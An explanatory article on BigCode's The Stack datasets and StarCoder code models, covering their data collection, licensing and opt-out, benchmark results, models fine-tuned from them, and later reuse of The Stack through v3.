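# Influence of BigCode's StarCoder models on the open code-model ecosystem

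## What BigCode released in 2022 and 2023

BigCode is an open research collaboration on language models for programming, led by the AI company Hugging Face and the business-software company ServiceNow. Its best-known releases are The Stack (October 2022), a public dataset of source code, and StarCoder (May 2023), a pair of code models. Other developers have since trained StarCoder further for their own purposes, and many more have used The Stack to train new models.

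A code model is a language model trained mainly to write, complete or explain code. It reads text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and learns to predict missing or following tokens from the rest. Its weights are the learned numbers it uses to make those predictions, and anyone who has them can run the model and train it further. Developers first set the weights in pretraining, a long and expensive run over a very large body of text or code. They may then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

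### Codex and the founding of BigCode

The leading code model in 2022 was OpenAI's Codex, which first powered the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. OpenAI sold access to Codex but did not release its weights. *The Stack* (Kocetkov, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI gathered 179 GB of Python files for training from 54 million public repositories (project folders) on the code-hosting site GitHub, but disclosed neither the files nor their licences. Some competitors were partly open. Salesforce published the weights of its CodeGen models but withheld the Python dataset used to train the best of them. Outsiders could therefore use such a model but could not reproduce it or find out whether their own code was in its training data.

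BigCode began with a conversation in Utrecht, according to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023). Harm de Vries of ServiceNow Research suggested to Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face that their companies jointly run an open collaboration, modelled on the BigScience workshop that had built the language model BLOOM. They announced BigCode on 26 September 2022. The technical goal was to match Codex with a model whose weights anyone could download. The planned size was 12 billion parameters (individual weights) at first and 15 billion by the time of the announcement.

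Anyone with a professional research background and time to contribute could apply, and by 4 May 2023 the project had 675 participants from 62 countries. Working groups made most decisions, and a steering committee led by de Vries and Leandro von Werra of Hugging Face resolved what the groups could not. The two companies covered the large costs. ServiceNow collected the data, and the companies' employees contributed the equivalent of six full-time posts. The project estimated that volunteers contributed at least as much. Training the main model, StarCoderBase, took 320,256 GPU hours on a Hugging Face cluster of 512 Nvidia A100 chips, equivalent to about 26 days of running the whole cluster.

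### The Stack

ServiceNow's team started work on the dataset months before the launch. They extracted 221 million repository names from a public log of GitHub activity between January 2015 and March 2022, and managed to download 137 million of the repositories. These held 51.8 billion files, but only about one in ten was unique. The unique files totaled 92 TB.

BigCode then filtered the code by licence. Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, allow almost any reuse, usually on condition that the author is credited. Copyleft licences, such as the GPL, also require derived works to carry the same terms. Kocetkov and colleagues excluded code under these licences because copyleft advocates had objected most strongly to AI training. Where GitHub's records gave no licence, the team ran a detection program on the repository. The program found no licence for more than 80% of repositories,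 and BigCode left their code out because authors keep all rights by default. The filter cut the code in the first release's 30 languages from 29 TB to 3.1 TB.

BigCode's filter kept a file if at least one repository containing it was permissively licensed. This rule kept permissively licensed files that someone had also copied into a copyleft project, but it also let in copyleft files that someone had wrongly copied into a permissively licensed project.

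Programmers copy one another's files and change a line or two, so the team also produced a version without near-duplicates. They computed a short fingerprint of the words in each file, grouped files with matching fingerprints, and removed some of those whose overlap (shared words divided by all the words in either file) exceeded 0.85. This removed 38.6% of the permissive files and more than half of the volume.

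The team tested each step by training small models of 350 million parameters on different versions of the Python data and scoring them on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks. The pass@1 score is the share of tasks a model solves at the first attempt. For models trained on permissively licensed code, near-deduplication raised the score from 11.0% to 13.9%, slightly above the 13.2% of a Codex model of similar size. Some training files contained test problems, and removing those files lowered the score to 12.9%. Permissive code was therefore enough to roughly match Codex at this size, but a model trained on code under all licences, cleaned in the same way, reached 17.3%. Much of that gap probably reflects quantity, as the unrestricted Python set was nearly four times as large before near-deduplication.

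In the dataset's first release, on 27 October 2022, the team mistakenly counted three weak copyleft licences (MPL, LGPL and EPL) as permissive. Version 1.1, on 1 December, dropped them, expanded the list of permissive licences to 193, and increased the number of programming languages from 30 to 358. The dataset roughly doubled to 6.4 TB, mostly because of the added languages, since the original 30 account for only about 3.4 TB. Version 1.2, in March 2023, added 54 GB of GitHub issues, where programmers report and discuss bugs.

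The Stack contains a great deal of code under licences that require attribution, and the terms of use in BigCode's *Dataset Card for The Stack* oblige users to honour attribution clauses. The Governance Card by Hughes and colleagues wrongly says that, because a code model cannot reliably credit its sources, "we chose to only keep licenses without an attribution clause". The licence list printed by Kocetkov and colleagues includes MIT and Apache 2.0, which both require users to preserve notices, as well as the BSD family, CC-BY-4.0 and a licence named BSD-3-Clause-Attribution. Excluding licences with attribution clauses would have removed most of the dataset, since MIT and Apache 2.0 alone cover about two thirds of the repositories for which the team found any licence.

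### StarCoder

BigCode released a trial model, SantaCoder, in December 2022, with 1.1 billion parameters and training data in three programming languages. For the full-size model, the team cleaned The Stack v1.2 again. *StarCoder* (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team chose 86 languages by volume and popularity, leaving Swift off the final list through human error. Eighteen volunteers inspected samples of 300 file types to exclude those that held mostly data or machine-generated text. The team also removed files containing problems or solutions from the main tests. The resulting dataset, released separately as StarCoderData, holds 783 GB, or about 250 billion tokens, according to BigCode's *StarCoder Training Dataset*.

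BigCode trained StarCoderBase, a model with 15.5 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens, or about four passes over StarCoderData. It then trained the model on another 35 billion tokens of Python, roughly two passes over the dataset's Python portion, to produce StarCoder.

Two features made the models practical as assistants inside a code editor. First, they could take in about 8,000 tokens at once, compared with 2,000 for many earlier code models, so they could use much more of the surrounding file. Second, they could fill in a missing piece of code based on the code on both sides of it. To teach them this, the team moved a middle piece to one end of the sequence in half of the code files used for training. In a test on single missing lines of Python, StarCoder restored 62% exactly, compared with 31% for Meta's InCoder.

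Li and colleagues reported these HumanEval results in 2023:

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Public weights | HumanEval pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | OpenAI | 175 billion | no | 45.9% |
| StarCoder | BigCode | 15.5 billion | yes | 33.6% |
| code-cushman-001 | OpenAI | 12 billion | no | 33.5% |
| StarCoderBase | BigCode | 15.5 billion | yes | 30.4% |
| CodeGen-Mono | Salesforce | 16 billion | yes | 29.3% |
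| LLaMA-65B | Meta | 65 billion | yes | 23.7% |
| CodeGeeX | Tsinghua University | 13 billion | yes | 22.9% |

BigCode had set out to match code-cushman-001, the version of OpenAI's Codex on sale at the time. StarCoder did so on HumanEval, where the two models' scores differed by a tenth of a point, less than one of the 164 tasks. It had a clearer lead on 1,000 data-science problems closer to everyday work, solving 26.0% to code-cushman-001's 18.1%. Results were mixed on versions of HumanEval translated into other programming languages, where StarCoderBase was about even with code-cushman-001 in JavaScript and well behind in Ruby. BigCode had reached its stated goal and had the best code model with public weights, but OpenAI's larger code-davinci-002 remained far ahead. StarCoderBase shared code-cushman-001's weakness in security. In scenarios designed to invite a vulnerability, about 40%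 of its valid completions contained one, against 42% for code-cushman-001.

### Opt-out, personal data and tracing

BigCode treated a permissive licence as a sign that the author welcomed reuse, but not as full consent, because many authors had chosen their licences before code models existed. It therefore let programmers opt out. From November 2022 they could use a web tool called "Am I in The Stack" to check whether the dataset included their repositories. At first, those who wanted to leave had to fill in a form, wait for an invitation to a private repository and post a request there, which BigCode verified by hand. By the time of StarCoder, the tool provided a ready-made link for opening a request on GitHub in two clicks, and BigCode automatically checked that the account making the request matched the repository's owner. Owners could withdraw all their repositories or only some, and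 could also withdraw their commits (recorded changes) and issues, as BigCode's *Datasets* explains.

After a valid request, BigCode removed the code from the next version of the dataset and kept a record of the request so that the code would stay out of later versions. The terms of use require everyone who uses The Stack to move to the newest usable version when BigCode announces one, so that removals also reach copies already downloaded. Users must impose the same terms on anyone they pass the dataset to. BigCode planned an update every three months, but v1.3, the next version after v1.2 in the v1 line, covers requests up to July 2026.

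BigCode acknowledged gaps in its opt-out process. Requests applied to individual repositories, so they did not cover copies that others had made in different repositories, as permissive licences allow. Removing code also could not change a model that had already trained on it. When the team prepared StarCoder's training data, 44 people had opted out. Users had downloaded The Stack 50,200 times by 3 May 2023.

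Public code also contains names, email addresses, passwords and secret keys that people left there by accident. To find them, Li and colleagues paid 1,399 crowd workers in 35 countries, who marked 22,950 items of personal data in 12,000 files of about 50 lines each. The team trained a small detection model on these examples, ran it over the training data and replaced what it flagged with placeholders or, for internet addresses, with dummy ones. On test files, the model detected 99% of email addresses and 97% of names but only 81% of secret keys. The team left usernames in the code because they were too hard to distinguish from ordinary code. This cleaning covered only StarCoderData. BigCode warns users that The Stack itself may still contain addresses and keys.

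Two search tools help programmers credit code that the model reproduces from its training data. The first quickly checks whether a 50-character string of the model's output also occurs in the training data. It uses a compressed fingerprint about 3% of the size of the data, so it occasionally reports false matches. The second is a full-text index that identifies the source file, its repository and its licence. BigCode built both into its demonstration plug-in for the VS Code editor. Neither tool separates distinctive work from boilerplate that thousands of projects share, and programmers who don't run a search won't learn that credit is due.

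### The OpenRAIL-M licence

BigCode released the weights of both models under OpenRAIL-M, an "open responsible AI licence" for models. Anyone may use, modify and share the models for free, and may sell products built on them. BigCode claims no rights in the code they generate. In return, users accept fourteen restrictions. They may not use the models to break the law, write malware, harass people, or spread personal data or falsehoods in order to harm someone. They also may not offer the output as a substitute for professional medical advice, or use the models for fully automated decisions in policing, justice, immigration or asylum. Anyone who publishes generated material must disclose that a machine produced it. BigCode states that, because of these restrictions, the licence does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source.

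Someone who shares a modified StarCoder may choose another licence, provided that it carries the same restrictions or similar ones with the same purpose. They must also include a copy of the original licence, keep all copyright and attribution notices, and document their changes at least as well as BigCode documented the original. "Sharing" includes offering the model as an online service, and a "modification" includes both a fine-tuned copy and a different model trained on text that StarCoder generated. In BigCode's example, a company that fine-tunes StarCoder into a commercial coding assistant must include the restrictions in its customers' terms of service. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the restrictions hold only as a contract, because nothing in the weights can enforce them.

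## Models built on StarCoder's weights, 2023 to 2024

StarCoder was good at continuing a program but poor at answering requests. When Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues asked it to explain functions in plain language for *OctoPack* (2023), it wrote more code instead. Most outsiders who built on the weights therefore began with instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on requests paired with good answers.

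Instruction tuning took far less compute than pretraining. WizardCoder, the best-known of these models, took 200 training steps on at most 210 million tokens, while BigCode had pretrained StarCoderBase on about five thousand times as many. A university group or a start-up could afford instruction tuning if someone else had paid for the pretraining and published the weights.

### WizardCoder

Researchers at Microsoft and Hong Kong Baptist University built WizardCoder within weeks of StarCoder's release. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WizardCoder*, started from Code Alpaca, a public set of about 20,000 simple programming tasks with answers. Their method, Evol-Instruct, uses a language model to rewrite each task into a harder one. The prompt asks for a slightly more difficult version and suggests one of five ways to get there:

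- add a requirement of about ten words
- replace a common requirement with a rarer, more specific one
- make the solution take more steps of reasoning
- include faulty code as a false lead
- set stricter demands on running time or memory (only now and then)

One original task was to write a database query that finds every item in the category "clothes". The first rewrite excluded the brand Nike. The second kept that condition and limited the price to between 100 and 500. The third added a choice of two colours, sorted the results by date and capped them at ten. Rewriting could also change a task's subject, as with a Java exercise about student records that had become a library lending system by its third rewrite.

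OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrote the tasks and wrote the answers. After each round of rewriting, the team fine-tuned StarCoder on the original tasks plus all the rewrites so far, and tested it on a separate set of problems to decide when to stop. Three rounds gave the best results and produced about 78,000 examples. To keep test problems out of the training set, the team found the five training examples most similar to each test problem and removed any that GPT-4 judged to be a match.

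StarCoder's HumanEval pass@1 rose from 33.6% to 57.3%. Luo and colleagues also tested how much of this came from the rewriting by comparing training sets of about equal size. The original Code Alpaca tasks alone brought StarCoder to 45.7%, and the first round of rewrites alone brought it to 56.1%. So more than half of the gain came from simple exercises, and the harder ones added about ten points. Better answers may explain part of those ten points, since GPT-3.5 wrote new answers for the rewritten tasks.

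WizardCoder's developers compared it with closed models by giving each a single attempt at every HumanEval task. WizardCoder solved 59.8%, ahead of Anthropic's Claude-Plus (53.0%) and Google's Bard (44.5%). In the same test set-up, GPT-4 scored 88.4% and GPT-3.5, accessed through OpenAI's paid service, scored 73.2%. The shared set-up makes 73.2% a fairer comparison than the 48.1% OpenAI had reported earlier for GPT-3.5, which would put WizardCoder ahead.

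WizardCoder, an open-weight model, thus owed much of its skill to a closed one. Muennighoff and colleagues objected to training on a closed model's output because closed services change without notice, the method only works while a stronger model exists to copy from, and copying can reinforce a model's tendency to make things up. OpenAI's terms also forbid customers to use its output to develop competing models. Muennighoff and colleagues noted that the clause's effect depends on legal interpretation, but they counted WizardCoder as commercially unusable in practice, even though StarCoder's own licence allows commercial use.

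GPT-3.5 was convenient as the rewriter but not necessary. When Luo and colleagues replaced it with Meta's open-weight Code Llama, which came out two months after the first WizardCoder, the fine-tuned StarCoder still reached 55.5%. With GPT-4, it reached 62.2%.

### Learning from ranked answers

*PanGu-Coder2* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, July 2023), from Huawei, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Peking University, combined Evol-Instruct with training on ranked answers. The team prepared 68,000 tasks and collected answers from both StarCoder and stronger "teacher" models. They ran each answer and ranked it according to whether it failed to compile, crashed, passed some tests or passed them all. They ranked the teacher's answer higher in a tie and discarded cases in which the teacher had done worse than StarCoder.

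They then trained StarCoder to reproduce the teacher's answer, as in ordinary fine-tuning, while penalizing it whenever it assigned a higher probability to its own, lower-ranked answer than to the teacher's. The penalty was the difference between the two answers' ranking scores multiplied by the difference between their average log-probabilities per token.

PanGu-Coder2 scored 61.6% on HumanEval, four points above WizardCoder. Luo and colleagues list it among the closed models, so Huawei seems to have built it on StarCoder's weights without publishing the resulting weights.

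Shen and colleagues also ran tests that put the HumanEval gains in perspective:

| Model | HumanEval | LeetCode puzzles solved, of 300 | CoderEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder | 32.9% | 33 | 37.8% |
| WizardCoder | 59.8% | 58 | 33.5% |
| PanGu-Coder2 | 62.2% | 72 | 38.3% |

The LeetCode puzzles are contest-style problems published after the cut-off of StarCoder's training data, so StarCoder can't have memorised the answers in pretraining. CoderEval consists of 230 functions from 43 real Python projects, and the right code for each depends on the code around it. On these, PanGu-Coder2 barely improved on StarCoder, and WizardCoder did worse. Training on self-contained exercises had mostly made StarCoder better at problems of that kind. Luo and colleagues' own results on 1,000 data-science problems fit this pattern, with WizardCoder solving 29.2% of them and StarCoder 26.0%.

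### OctoCoder and StarChat

BigCode's own contributors looked for training examples they could make without a closed model. Muennighoff and colleagues used commits, which pair a code change with a short message from the programmer. The message can serve as the request, the old code as the input and the new code as the answer. The team released CommitPack, 4 terabytes of commits in 350 programming languages, all under licences that allow commercial use. They kept only commits that changed a single file, so that the message would describe the change closely.

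A much stricter filter produced CommitPackFT, a 2-gigabyte selection of commits whose messages read like instructions. Each message had to begin with a command such as "Verify", be longer than one word and not refer to outside material. OctoCoder is StarCoder fine-tuned on 5,000 of these commits and 8,587 conversations from OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written dialogues. It scored 46.2% on HumanEval, which was the best result at the time for a model trained without OpenAI output, but 11 points below WizardCoder.

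OctoCoder did better at repairing code. Muennighoff and colleagues planted a bug in the solution to each HumanEval task in six programming languages and asked models to fix it. OctoCoder fixed 27.0% of the bugs on average, compared with 25.7% for WizardCoder, 13.4% for StarCoder and 47.8% for GPT-4.

OctoCoder probably doubled StarCoder's score more by changing how the model responds than by adding new knowledge. In BigCode's *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), Lozhkov, Li and colleagues gave the same test to the original StarCoderBase. It fixed 12.1% of the bugs when they phrased the task as an instruction, but 26.7% when they laid it out as a commit. The commit format brought StarCoderBase within a percentage point of OctoCoder without any fine-tuning.

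Hugging Face's StarChat models were conversational assistants built on the StarCoder family. The second version, StarChat-β, started from StarCoderPlus, a variant that BigCode had trained further on English web text. Muennighoff and colleagues measured its HumanEval score at 33.5%, no better than StarCoder's, but it could explain code, which StarCoder could not. Hugging Face's *Model Card for StarChat-β* reports that the developers trained it on an "uncensored" set of OpenAssistant dialogues because removing the set's alignment made the model more helpful at coding. They warned that it would probably produce harmful text on request and recommended it only for education and research. StarChat-β kept the OpenRAIL-M licence, which bans harmful uses, although the developers had removed training that might have discouraged them.

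### SQLCoder and commercial use

Companies also fine-tuned StarCoder for narrow commercial tasks. ServiceNow built a text-to-code product on StarCoderBase and, according to Lozhkov and colleagues, estimated that it raised developer productivity by 52%. The start-up Defog, which documented its work in more detail, built SQLCoder to turn questions such as "who are the 10 most recent users from Toronto" into SQL, the standard language for querying databases.

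Defog's customers in healthcare, finance and government could not let sensitive data leave their own servers, as Srivastava and Aw (2023) explain in *Open-sourcing SQLCoder*, so they could not use OpenAI's online models. They could run SQLCoder on their own machines, and a compressed version fit on a high-end consumer graphics card with 20 GB of memory.

Defog's staff prepared 10,537 training questions about databases with ten different schemas (layouts of tables and columns). They sorted the questions by difficulty and trained StarCoder first on the easy and medium ones, then on the hard ones. The second stage added about 7 percentage points.

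The test set had 175 questions on seven schemas that did not appear in the training data. Marking the answers was awkward because several different queries can be right. Someone who asks for the latest users from Toronto might want their usernames or their full names, for instance. Defog wrote its own program to judge correctness and published it together with the questions. Defog reports these results:

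| Model | Correct queries |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74.3% |
| SQLCoder | 64.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.6% |
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | 54.3% |
| WizardCoder | 52.0% |
| StarCoder | 45.1% |

SQLCoder beat GPT-3.5 by only seven questions on a test that Defog designed itself, which is weak evidence that it was the better model. There is much stronger evidence that it improved on StarCoder, which it beat by 34 questions, though the gains were uneven. Correct queries rose from 6 to 20 out of 35 on questions about ratios, but only from 18 to 20 on questions that combine several tables. WizardCoder's general training had also helped, but only about a third as much as Defog's specialised examples.

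Defog built one more version of SQLCoder, SQLCoder2, on StarCoder. Wong, Aw and Srivastava (2023) announced it on 3 October in *Open-sourcing SQLCoder2-15b and SQLCoder-7b*, and Defog reported an accuracy of 77.5%, against 82.0% for GPT-4 that month. Srivastava, Aw and Wong (2024) presented the next large version in January in *Open-sourcing SQLCoder-70B, the state of the art in text to SQL generation*. This model was fine-tuned from Code Llama instead and reached 93%. A small version followed in February, and the European Open Source AI Index, a catalogue of how open AI models are, lists Code Llama as its base too. Defog now marks the original StarCoder-based model as outdated and directs users to the small version, which has half as many parameters.

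### The move to other base models

Defog's switch was typical. A fine-tuning recipe consists mainly of examples, which developers can reuse on any model whose weights they can download, so they had little reason to stay with StarCoder once a stronger base model appeared.

Meta released Code Llama on 24 August 2023, less than four months after StarCoder. Its 34-billion-parameter Python version scored 53.7% on HumanEval before any instruction tuning, close to the 57.3% that WizardCoder had reached by instruction-tuning StarCoder. Luo and colleagues then fine-tuned the Code Llama model on their Evol-Instruct examples and got 71.5%. Code Llama's larger size accounts for some of the difference between the two fine-tuned models.

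The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Coder in November 2023. On 4 January 2024, according to the project's *WizardCoder* page, the WizardCoder team released a version based on the 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder that scored 79.9%. WizardCoder, the most successful StarCoder derivative, had changed base models twice in seven months.

BigCode released StarCoder2 in February 2024, in sizes of 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters. It trained the models on 3.3 to 4.3 trillion tokens, drawn from a dataset four times as large as the first StarCoder's. Lozhkov and colleagues compared the new models with their rivals before instruction tuning, using benchmarks that included HumanEval+ and DS-1000. HumanEval+ has the same tasks as HumanEval but about 80 times as many tests, so it catches wrong solutions that the original misses. DS-1000 is a set of 1,000 data-science problems.

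| Model | Developer | Parameters | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | DS-1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase | BigCode | 15 billion | 29.3% | 25.6% | 23.8% |
| StarCoder2-7B | BigCode | 7 billion | 35.4% | 29.9% | 27.8% |
| StarCoder2-15B | BigCode | 15 billion | 46.3% | 37.8% | 33.8% |
| Code Llama | Meta | 13 billion | 37.8% | 32.3% | 25.1% |
| Code Llama | Meta | 34 billion | 48.2% | 44.3% | 34.3% |
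| DeepSeek-Coder | DeepSeek | 6.7 billion | 47.6% | 39.6% | 28.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | DeepSeek | 33 billion | 54.3% | 46.3% | 40.2% |

StarCoder2-15B was a large advance on its predecessor. It clearly beat the Code Llama model of similar size and nearly matched the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama on data science tasks. It also outperformed the largest DeepSeek-Coder in some less common programming languages (43.8% to 36.5% in Lua) and on tests of mathematics and of predicting what a program will do. But a DeepSeek model less than half its size scored slightly higher on ordinary Python tasks. The mid-sized StarCoder2 model was further behind, and Lozhkov and colleagues could not explain why.

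Like Salesforce before them, Meta and DeepSeek published their weights but not their training data. Lozhkov and colleagues point out that other developers therefore cannot check how many test problems were in the training set. BigCode removed known test problems from its data, but nobody outside Meta and DeepSeek can confirm that they did the same, so the scores above are less certain. Few fine-tuners seem to have preferred StarCoder2 for this reason, since they needed the weights and a high starting score but not the original data.

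### StarCoder2-Instruct

BigCode's last major step in this line removed both closed models and human-written answers from instruction tuning. *SelfCodeAlign* (Wei, Cassano and colleagues, 2024) describes how StarCoder2-15B generated its own training examples. The researchers filtered 5 million documented Python functions from The Stack down to 250,000 of good quality. The model listed the programming concepts in each function, such as pattern matching, and used them to write a new task at a randomly chosen difficulty. It then wrote several solutions to each task, along with tests for them. The researchers ran the tests and kept only the solutions that passed. This removes code that plainly doesn't work, but a wrong solution can still pass if the model's test contains the same mistake.

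Fine-tuning on about 50,000 of these examples raised the model's HumanEval score from 46.3% to 72.6%, according to BigCode's *starcoder2-15b-instruct-v0.1* model card. That is well above WizardCoder's 57.3%, although StarCoder2 was also a stronger base model. According to the card, the training focused on Python tasks that a computer can check, and the model may do less well in other languages.

Wei and colleagues then compared training a base model on examples it wrote itself with training the same model on examples from other models. It scored 67.1% on HumanEval+ with its own examples, 59.1% with examples made using Evol-Instruct and GPT-3.5, and 65.9% with answers taken directly from the newer GPT-4o. The researchers suggest that a model learns more easily from text that resembles its own output, as long as the teacher is not far stronger.

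These experiments used CodeQwen1.5-7B, which the Chinese company Alibaba had released in April 2024, as the base model instead of StarCoder2. The research team included BigCode's leaders, de Vries and von Werra. Before instruction tuning, CodeQwen scored 45.7% on HumanEval+, eight points more than StarCoder2-15B, which has about twice as many parameters. It also solved 19.3% of programming puzzles published from September 2023 onwards, which are less likely to have been in its training data, compared with 14.5% for StarCoder2. Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version, whose training methods the company did not disclose, scored 77.7% on HumanEval+, ten points above the best result Wei and colleagues achieved with open methods.

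## The Stack in other developers' training data, 2023 to 2026

By 2024 most fine-tuners had switched from StarCoder to other models. But developers who pretrain their own models need code rather than weights, and The Stack was the largest public collection of code.

In 2023, four companies used the first version of The Stack to pretrain small code models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. Replit trained Replit-Code on 20 programming languages from the near-deduplicated version. Salesforce, which had withheld the data behind its best earlier models, trained CodeGen2.5 on StarCoderData. Stability AI trained StableCode on popular languages from The Stack v1.2, and the start-up Deci trained DeciCoder on the Python, Java and JavaScript parts of StarCoderData.

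### The Stack v2

BigCode released The Stack v2 in February 2024, together with StarCoder2. It built the dataset from the archive of Software Heritage, a non-profit that collects and preserves public source code, instead of downloading GitHub again. Lozhkov and colleagues took the latest version of each GitHub repository's main branch from the archive's September 2023 records. The result was 67.5 TB of code in more than 600 languages, about ten times the size of v1.

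GitHub's records listed no licence for 97% of the repositories. For these, BigCode ran ScanCode, a licence-detection program, on files likely to state a licence, such as LICENSE or README, and applied any licence it found to all files in the same folder and its subfolders. BigCode excluded code under copyleft and commercial licences but, unlike in v1, kept code with no licence.

Much of the raw material was of little use for training. The Stack v2 held 6.5 TB in 32 popular languages after near-deduplication, and further filters cut this to 1.9 TB. HTML alone fell from 2.4 TB to 99 GB. BigCode kept a web page only if its visible text was at least 100 characters long and made up at least a fifth of the file.

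BigCode published The Stack v2 as a list of file identifiers, so anyone who wanted to train on it first had to fetch the file contents from Software Heritage.

### Models trained on The Stack in 2025 and 2026

Much of the later use of The Stack v2 was through smaller datasets that other teams had filtered from it. For Stack-Edu, Hugging Face used a separate classifier for each programming language to score files by how useful they would be for learning to program, and kept the higher-scoring ones.

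Stack-Edu was the only dedicated source of code in the pretraining of Olmo 3, a family of general-purpose language models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. The institute publishes all of Olmo's training data along with the weights. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that Stack-Edu held 137 billion tokens. The models trained on it about three times, so it supplied 409 billion tokens, or 6.9% of the pretraining mix. To choose the proportions of programming languages, the team trained many tiny models on different mixtures and used their test results to predict the best mixture. That mixture contained more Python and less Java and Markdown than Stack-Edu, and improved results on all but two of the team's coding tests.

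After pretraining, the team trained Olmo 3 on another 100 billion tokens of higher-quality text. Stack-Edu supplied 10% of those tokens, mostly from its highest-scoring files. In half of the files, the model had to fill in a missing middle section, as in StarCoder2's training.

Another 10% came from CraneCode, a Python dataset. Ettinger and colleagues modelled it on the SwallowCode dataset because they wanted a version under a permissive licence. They took Python files from a small, heavily filtered version of The Stack v2 and removed those with syntax errors or poor scores from an automatic style checker. A language model then rewrote each file twice, first to improve its style and then the code itself. In a trial with 5 billion tokens of CraneCode, a partly trained model's HumanEval score rose by 5.0 points, compared with 10.3 for SwallowCode. With 12.5 billion tokens of CraneCode, the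 gain was 13.5 points.

The finished Olmo 3.1 Think, a 32-billion-parameter model that relied on public code, came close to Alibaba's Qwen 3 model of the same size, a leading open-weight model whose training data is secret. The two were about level on HumanEval+, where Olmo scored 91.5% and Qwen 3 scored 91.2%, but Qwen 3 led on the harder LiveCodeBench, 90.2% to 83.3%. Olmo's developers also trained it extensively on worked reasoning after pretraining, so it is unclear how much of its coding skill came from The Stack.

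Companies have used The Stack to save work and reduce legal risk. *State-of-the-Art Small Language Coder Model* (2025) describes Mify-Coder, a 2.5-billion-parameter code model from the Indian IT company Infosys. Code made up 78% of the training tokens and came "primarily" from The Stack v2, though Infosys does not give the exact share. The developers preferred existing datasets to raw sources to save time and money, and they noted that v2 excludes copyleft and commercially licensed code.

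The Italian IT company Engineering Group was still using StarCoderData in 2026. It pretrained EngGPT2, a general-purpose model for Italian and English, in three stages of 600 billion, 1.5 trillion and 400 billion tokens, and StarCoderData made up 12%, 7% and 12% of these stages respectively (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026, *EngGPT2*). That comes to about 225 billion tokens, or 9% of the total, which is roughly one pass over the whole dataset. An Nvidia dataset supplied another 100 billion tokens of code. Much of what EngGPT2 learned about programming therefore came from code that BigCode had collected in 2022. Engineering Group added its own copyright filter but otherwise relied on the datasets' creators for cleaning.

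In *OctoLong*, university researchers Paul, Helm and colleagues (2026) combined several of these sources to train Qwen 3 models further to handle longer inputs. Their 50-billion-token mix included 2.8 million documents that another project had filtered from The Stack v2, 1.9 million documents from CraneCode and 55,000 GitHub discussions from The Stack v1, but only 61,000 documents taken directly from v2. As more developers use such derived datasets, it becomes harder to tell from a model's documentation that some of its training code came through BigCode.

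These examples come from developers who disclose their data. *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, also names Nvidia and JetBrains as companies that trained on earlier versions of The Stack. Developers who keep their training data secret may have used The Stack too, but outsiders cannot count them.

### The Stack v3

Hugging Face's code research team released The Stack v3 in July 2026. BigCode did not produce this version, though the team credits BigCode's earlier work on filtering, personal data and governance. The team listed every repository that appeared in a public log of GitHub activity or in Software Heritage's records, then downloaded the current version of each from GitHub. It skipped forks (copies of someone else's repository) with fewer than five stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. The crawl ended on 7 August 2025 and covered 224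 million repositories.

Hugging Face compares the three versions as follows:

| | v1 | v2 | v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of newest code | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
| Full dataset | 6.4 TB | 67.5 TB | 113.7 TB |
| After near-deduplication | 2.9 TB | 32.1 TB | 99.3 TB |
| Training set, in tokens | about 200 billion | about 550 billion | about 4.9 trillion |
| Programming languages | 358 | 618 | 713 |

The training set grew ninefold from v2 to v3, but the full dataset did not double. Most of the growth therefore came from keeping a larger share of the code rather than from two more years of new code on GitHub.

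Version 3 includes the files themselves, so developers no longer have to fetch them from Software Heritage. Each entry in the training set is a whole repository. DeepLearning.AI argues that this suits coding assistants, which increasingly have to trace how a function in one file depends on definitions in another. It also notes that a 2025 crawl contains a substantial amount of code written with AI, so new models will learn partly from the output of older ones.

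Paul and colleagues, writing in August 2026, trained on v2 but used v3 for comparison. They looked for tokens that a model predicts much better when it can see far back in the text, since these teach it to use distant information. Such tokens made up 1.8% of the v3 sample and about 7% of the team's own examples, in which each file came with the code it calls from other repositories. Whole repositories thus give a model some practice in using distant information, but much of the code a program depends on is in outside libraries.

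As with v1, the cleaning of personal data in v3 covered only the training set, not the full version. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* warns that the full files may contain credentials and makes users responsible for removing personal data.

### Near-deduplication and the bug in v2

While building v3, Hugging Face's team discovered that a bug had made v2's near-deduplication discard more files than intended.

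Comparing every possible pair of files would take far too long, so both versions use a shortcut called MinHash. The program breaks each file into words and lists every run of five consecutive words. The similarity J of files A and B is their overlap, measured as for v1 but with these runs in place of single words:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A hash function turns each run into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same run. The program hashes every run in a file and keeps only the smallest number. Every run in the two files is equally likely to produce the smallest number overall, and the files' smallest numbers match only if both files contain that run, so the chance of a match is J. The program repeats this with 256 hash functions and uses the share of matches as its estimate of J.

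To avoid comparing all these lists with one another, the program divides each list into b groups of r numbers. It considers two files only if they agree on every number in at least one group. The chance of this is

1 − (1 − J^r)^b

which is close to zero for dissimilar files and rises steeply around a chosen level of similarity, 0.7 in both v2 and v3. The program then joins matching files into clusters and keeps one file from each, preferring repositories with more stars.

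This depends on splitting the text into words correctly. The v2 program split it at the pattern \W, which matches any single character other than a letter, digit or underscore. It should have used \W+, which treats a run of such characters as one break. For example, the C++ line "#include &lt;vector&gt;" should yield the words "include" and "vector". Splitting on \W also yields three empty strings: before the hash sign, between the space and the opening bracket, and after the closing bracket.

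Code is full of punctuation and indentation, so many runs of five pieces were mostly empty. Unrelated files shared these runs, and the program wrongly removed them as near-duplicates. Version 3 fixes this and also checks the estimated similarity of each proposed pair before accepting it.

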